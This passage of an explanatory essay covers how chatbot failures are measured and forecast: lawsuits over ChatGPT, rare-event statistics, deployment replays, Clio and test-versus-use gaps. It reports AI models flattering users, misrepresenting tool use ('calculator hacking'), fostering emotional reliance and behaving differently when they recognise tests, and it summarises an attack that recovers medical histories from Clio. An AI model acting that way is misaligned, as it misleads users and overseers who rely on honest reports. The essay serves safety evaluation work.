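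No such list exists for the lawsuits. Most people who get bad advice never sue, and people usually have no reason to tell a reporter about good advice. The thirty-three coordinated suits could therefore represent nearly all the serious harm ChatGPT has done or a tiny fraction of it.

Establishing cause is harder still. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 800 million people, that would be 80,000 deaths even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some would have talked to it about dying. If ChatGPT raised the number of deaths by 1%, it would cause 800 a year, but nobody could identify them by reading about individual cases. A collection of tragic transcripts could exist whether ChatGPT had no effect, increased the number of deaths, or prevented more than it caused. Prevented deaths are easy to miss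 because a person who changes their mind after a conversation rarely becomes a news story.

The evidence about cause is better for the GPT-4o update. The flattery became noticeably worse after OpenAI changed the model, and the company removed it by restoring the old version. The update therefore very likely caused the flattery, but this evidence does not show that it caused any particular user's later decision. OpenAI published no measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

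Readers can use a transcript to compare what ChatGPT wrote to someone who later died with OpenAI's published rules. But a jury may have to decide, with incomplete evidence, whether the person would have lived if the replies had been different. Its verdict would apply only to that person and would not establish how often ChatGPT's replies contribute to deaths among other users. OpenAI may also have to hand over internal records during these cases. If they become public, they could be more useful to researchers than a verdict, because they might show which dangers the company had tested for and what it knew when it released each model.

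## What a limited test can rule out, and how real use is turned into tests

A transcript can show that a model sometimes fails, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often, and can estimate that by grading a sample of conversations. If the developer sorts them by use, the overall failure rate is a sum:

overall failure rate = sum, over all uses, of (share of conversations × failure rate in that use)

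Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 usage study. If they make up the same share of conversations and the model handles 20% of those conversations badly, they add only 0.38 percentage points to the overall rate of badly handled conversations (20% of 1.9%).

Improvements elsewhere can easily hide a change of that size. Suppose an update cuts failures in practical guidance, which is 29% of use, from 5% to 3%, while failures in relationship advice rise from 5% to 25%. The first change lowers the overall failure rate by 0.58 percentage points and the second raises it by 0.38, so the overall rate falls by 0.2 points even though one in four relationship conversations now fails.

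### What 38 good answers can rule out

Reporting each use separately solves that problem but leaves few conversations to judge each one by. A random sample of 2,000 conversations contains about 38 about relationships. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

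1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 38 conversations it gives 7.9%, and solving the first line exactly gives 7.6%. The true failure rate could be zero, but a model with a true rate of 7.6% would still show no failures in 38 conversations one time in 20.

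| Random sample | Conversations about relationships | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 20,000 | 380 | 0.8% |
| 200,000 | 3,800 | 0.08% |

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT roughly 47.5 million messages a day about relationships. If a model that had passed the smallest test in the table gave bad replies to 7.6% of those messages, that would be 3.6 million bad replies a day.

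The rule assumes the conversations are independent. Thirty-eight conversations from four people, or 38 versions of the same story, contain much less information than 38 unrelated ones. The 64 emergency answers in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health had this problem, since they came from four scenarios. The sample must also represent real use, which it won't if people with the most private problems have opted out. The grader also has to recognise every failure. A grader that misses half of them raises the limit for 38 conversations from 7.6% to about 15%.

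### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A test with no failures can still be informative, because some answers come closer to failing than others. A model's answers vary, so the same question might get 9,999 safe replies and one harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful reply the question's elicitation probability. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a question with no chance of a harmful reply from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

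Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated this probability for every question in a small test and looked at how the highest values grew as they added questions. Here is an invented example that follows the pattern they rely on:

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest question gets a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
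| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the number of zeros halves, from eight to four to two to one. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no harmful reply. But among 100,000 questions of the same kind, at least one is forecast to get a harmful reply about a tenth of the times it is asked.

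The real method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). This pattern then becomes a straight line when the score is plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a straight line, but only far enough into the tail. Ten points from a small test may not reach that far.

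The researchers tested whether a model would reveal dangerous information, using 900 questions to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. In these tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

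For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled many full replies to each question. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they covered no more than 10,000 questions.

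The most important assumption is that people will ask the same mix of questions after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test questions to one day of ChatGPT messages takes more than six.

By the rule of three, a tester needs to sample about 30,000 full replies for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this number by sampling from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. For example, if 50 of the copy's 500 replies are bad, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each bad reply, the original's estimated failure rate is 10% divided by 1,000, or 1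 in 10,000.

The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and the method also worked for flattery and false statements. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so a developer could use it on its own model but an outsider couldn't use it on ChatGPT.

### How test settings differ from use

Even a large test can mislead if its questions differ from the ones people ask. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. The new wording sometimes changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They tested small open models, so larger commercial ones may be less sensitive. But a developer that tests one wording of a question about, say, stopping a medicine can't assume the result holds for other wordings.

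Real conversations are often longer than test ones, and the chatbot may remember weeks of earlier conversations. Memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, and a tester who starts with a new account and sends a single message would miss this kind of effect.

The product also matters, because researchers usually test a model through the API, while most people use a website or app that adds its own instructions, tools and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through the API and the chatbot interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, ran every question five times, and submitted the two copies within seconds of each other. They turned off memory, and also turned off web search and other tools wherever the product allowed it.

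Every system scored lower in the chat interface than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The chat versions were also slightly less consistent when asked the same question again. Some tests showed much larger differences. One benchmark measures sycophancy by describing a personal conflict twice, with the moral roles reversed, and counting how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on it in the chat interface, and one version of Gemini scored 19 points worse. Those differences matter far more to someone asking who was right in an argument than the average does, since the average comes mostly from general-knowledge and reasoning tests.

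The order of the systems also changed. The correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. API scores can therefore show that one model is much better than another, but they are a poor guide to small differences.

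Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the chat results by changing the API's settings. Adding system prompts published online reduced the average size of the gap from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five systems they tried. These averages ignore which version did better, so they are larger than 3.4. The companies don't reveal exactly which model runs behind each interface, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. The researchers also turned off features that ordinary users leave on, so the gap for those users could be larger or smaller.

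Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 identified about 99% or more of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

### Sorting conversations to find unexpected uses

One remedy is to look at real conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. With fixed categories, like the 24 in OpenAI's usage study, a use nobody had thought of would disappear into "other" or the nearest match. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system that forms the categories from the conversations themselves:

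1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A final check removes any description that still contains private information.

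Analysts can then browse thousands of groups, arranged from broad to narrow. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right broad category. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which change topic more often.

Clio found groups of people using Claude to interpret dreams and to run tabletop role-playing games. It also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters for harmful conversations wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. In another case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated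 operation, and the company removed the accounts.

In October 2024 Anthropic ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer, because it knew that its testers could not have anticipated every risk. Clio is well suited to this, but it finds a problem only after people have started to encounter it, and only if the problem is common enough to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour never happens. It also analyses only the conversation, so it can't show whether someone followed the advice.

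The results also depend on the questions that analysts ask the model. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, but this figure depends on how Claude interpreted "consequential".

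### The privacy cost of Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's output from an analysis of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in its group descriptions. That is evidence about ordinary conversations, but an attacker would try to create unusual ones. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Their success rate fell when Clio processed more conversations at once.

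Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described protections it was exploring. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knew one, might plant conversations in the data. Nobody has shown that such an attack would work on the live system, where the attacker's conversations would be a tiny fraction of the total.

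The term "privacy-preserving" describes Anthropic's use of Clio for published research much better than its use for safety investigations. The investigations skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company could hardly ban a network of abusive accounts without being able to trace them.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

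Clio can be used to study a model only after people have started using it. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, originally called production evaluations, uses real conversations to test a model before release. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds. OpenAI uses the counts as a forecast, which it can check by measuring the same things after release.

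OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series. For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, got 7 of 13 right. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5.

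That is impressive for a method that needs no hand-written questions. But a developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and this turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better. Here are some of those categories, with the number of undesired replies per 100,000:

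| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The replays clearly showed in advance that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tool use more often, but they underestimated how often "calculator hacking" would occur by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model does a sum with its web browser and presents this as a search.

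The results for personal conversations are more worrying. Compared with GPT-5.2's real record, the forecasts pointed to slight improvements in emotional reliance and mental health, but both got worse, and undesired replies involving emotional reliance became two and a half times as common. The rates for mental health and self-harm are low and rest on few cases, so chance may explain part of the errors in those two rows.

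Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which OpenAI can fix. Each replay also contains only one new reply, which could be a problem because emotional reliance may build up over many. But simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The method is meant to inform release decisions, but the figures in the table weren't available when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before the launch, then improved the software and registered a second set after it. The figures come from the second set, and they are still a fair test of the method because the forecasts were registered before the researchers looked at the results.

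### What replays leave out

The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as business accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. The forecast therefore misses conversations about an uploaded blood-test report, or about an affair discussed in a Temporary Chat. Replaying also requires the text of people's conversations, whereas Clio's analysts normally see only descriptions of groups of conversations. OpenAI automatically removes names and other identifying details and publishes only totals, but a detailed account of a divorce may identify someone even without names.

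OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure occurring at exactly that rate would happen 12,500 times a day.

Finding a new kind of failure takes more than one example, because an audit has to detect a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new behaviours at once, they calculated that they could rule out, at 95% confidence, only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000, but only if a single occurrence were enough for discovery. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. OpenAI has also described a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers and a reasoning model to select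 the conversations most worth examining.

A larger sample of old conversations would not solve the problem of new uses, because it would only show what people wanted from an older model, and people stop asking a model for things it can't do. Few users would have kept asking a chatbot to decode Napoleonic ciphers if it only produced nonsense, so replaying their conversations would probably have told OpenAI little about GPT-6 Astra's skill at code-breaking. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 releases that were fairly similar to one another, and they caution that their results don't show how well the method would cope with a sudden jump in what a model can do.

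### Volunteers and outside testers

Letting some people use a new model early can reveal new uses, because they can ask it for anything. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can hold long conversations with the model and explain what felt wrong, which gives developers more detail than a thumbs-down rating.

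Volunteers are still a small and unusual group. If 1,000 of them had ten conversations each and used the model like everyone else, about 190 conversations would concern relationships. Even if the model failed in none of those, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. Many volunteers would probably be enthusiasts who tried coding puzzles instead. They may also like flawed responses, as users did in GPT-4o's live test. Their written feedback would help only if OpenAI gave it more weight than it gave its own testers' doubts in April 2025.

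Outside testers can choose questions that a company would rather not ask, but they don't have its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Because they work at OpenAI, they could compare the results for five of its models with real use. About 95% of the estimated misalignment rates were within a factor of 11 of the true rates.

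An outside group could therefore tell a common failure from a very rare one, but often couldn't tell whether a new model was twice as bad as the last. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates were much worse for failures involving agents, which hardly existed when people wrote these chats.

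WildChat is also a poor source of long or private conversations. About 67% of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. People who knew researchers would publish their chats had good reason to avoid intimate subjects. Outsiders can test the public product directly, as Wang and colleagues did, but the companies' terms may forbid the automation that makes a large test practical.

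### From use to test to training target

A developer that finds a use or a failure can build a test for it and then train the next model to do better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an example involving a model made for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's behaviour and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

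The same process usually takes longer with the public. Health questions were an untargeted use in 2023, but OpenAI now tests and trains for them. For personal advice, there are now at least standard tests for emotional reliance.

A developer can also use what it learns from real use to train a model without copying anyone's conversation. Willison quotes Anthropic staff on how they used Clio to make Claude refuse less often. They looked at the topics people raised, then hired people to write training data on those topics and generated synthetic data as well. This protects privacy better than training on the chats, but the new data may lack the details that made the original conversations difficult. A writer who knows only that people ask about "conflict with relatives" has to guess what the conflicts are and how people describe them.

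Common uses are the most likely to be turned into tests, because they form large groups in Clio, appear often in replays and generate many complaints. A use that makes up one conversation in a million may do none of these, even if mistakes there are unusually dangerous. Developers can test for such dangers deliberately, as they do for help with weapons, but only if someone thinks of them first.

Training on a failure also changes what the test can show. Suppose a developer collects 40 conversations in which its model gave bad relationship advice, and trains the next model until it handles all 40 well. The developer can't use the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate is below 7.5%, because it picked these conversations for their failures and then trained the model on them. It would need a new random sample to estimate the rate, preferably of conversations with the new model, since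 some people will ask that model for help they wouldn't have sought from the old one.
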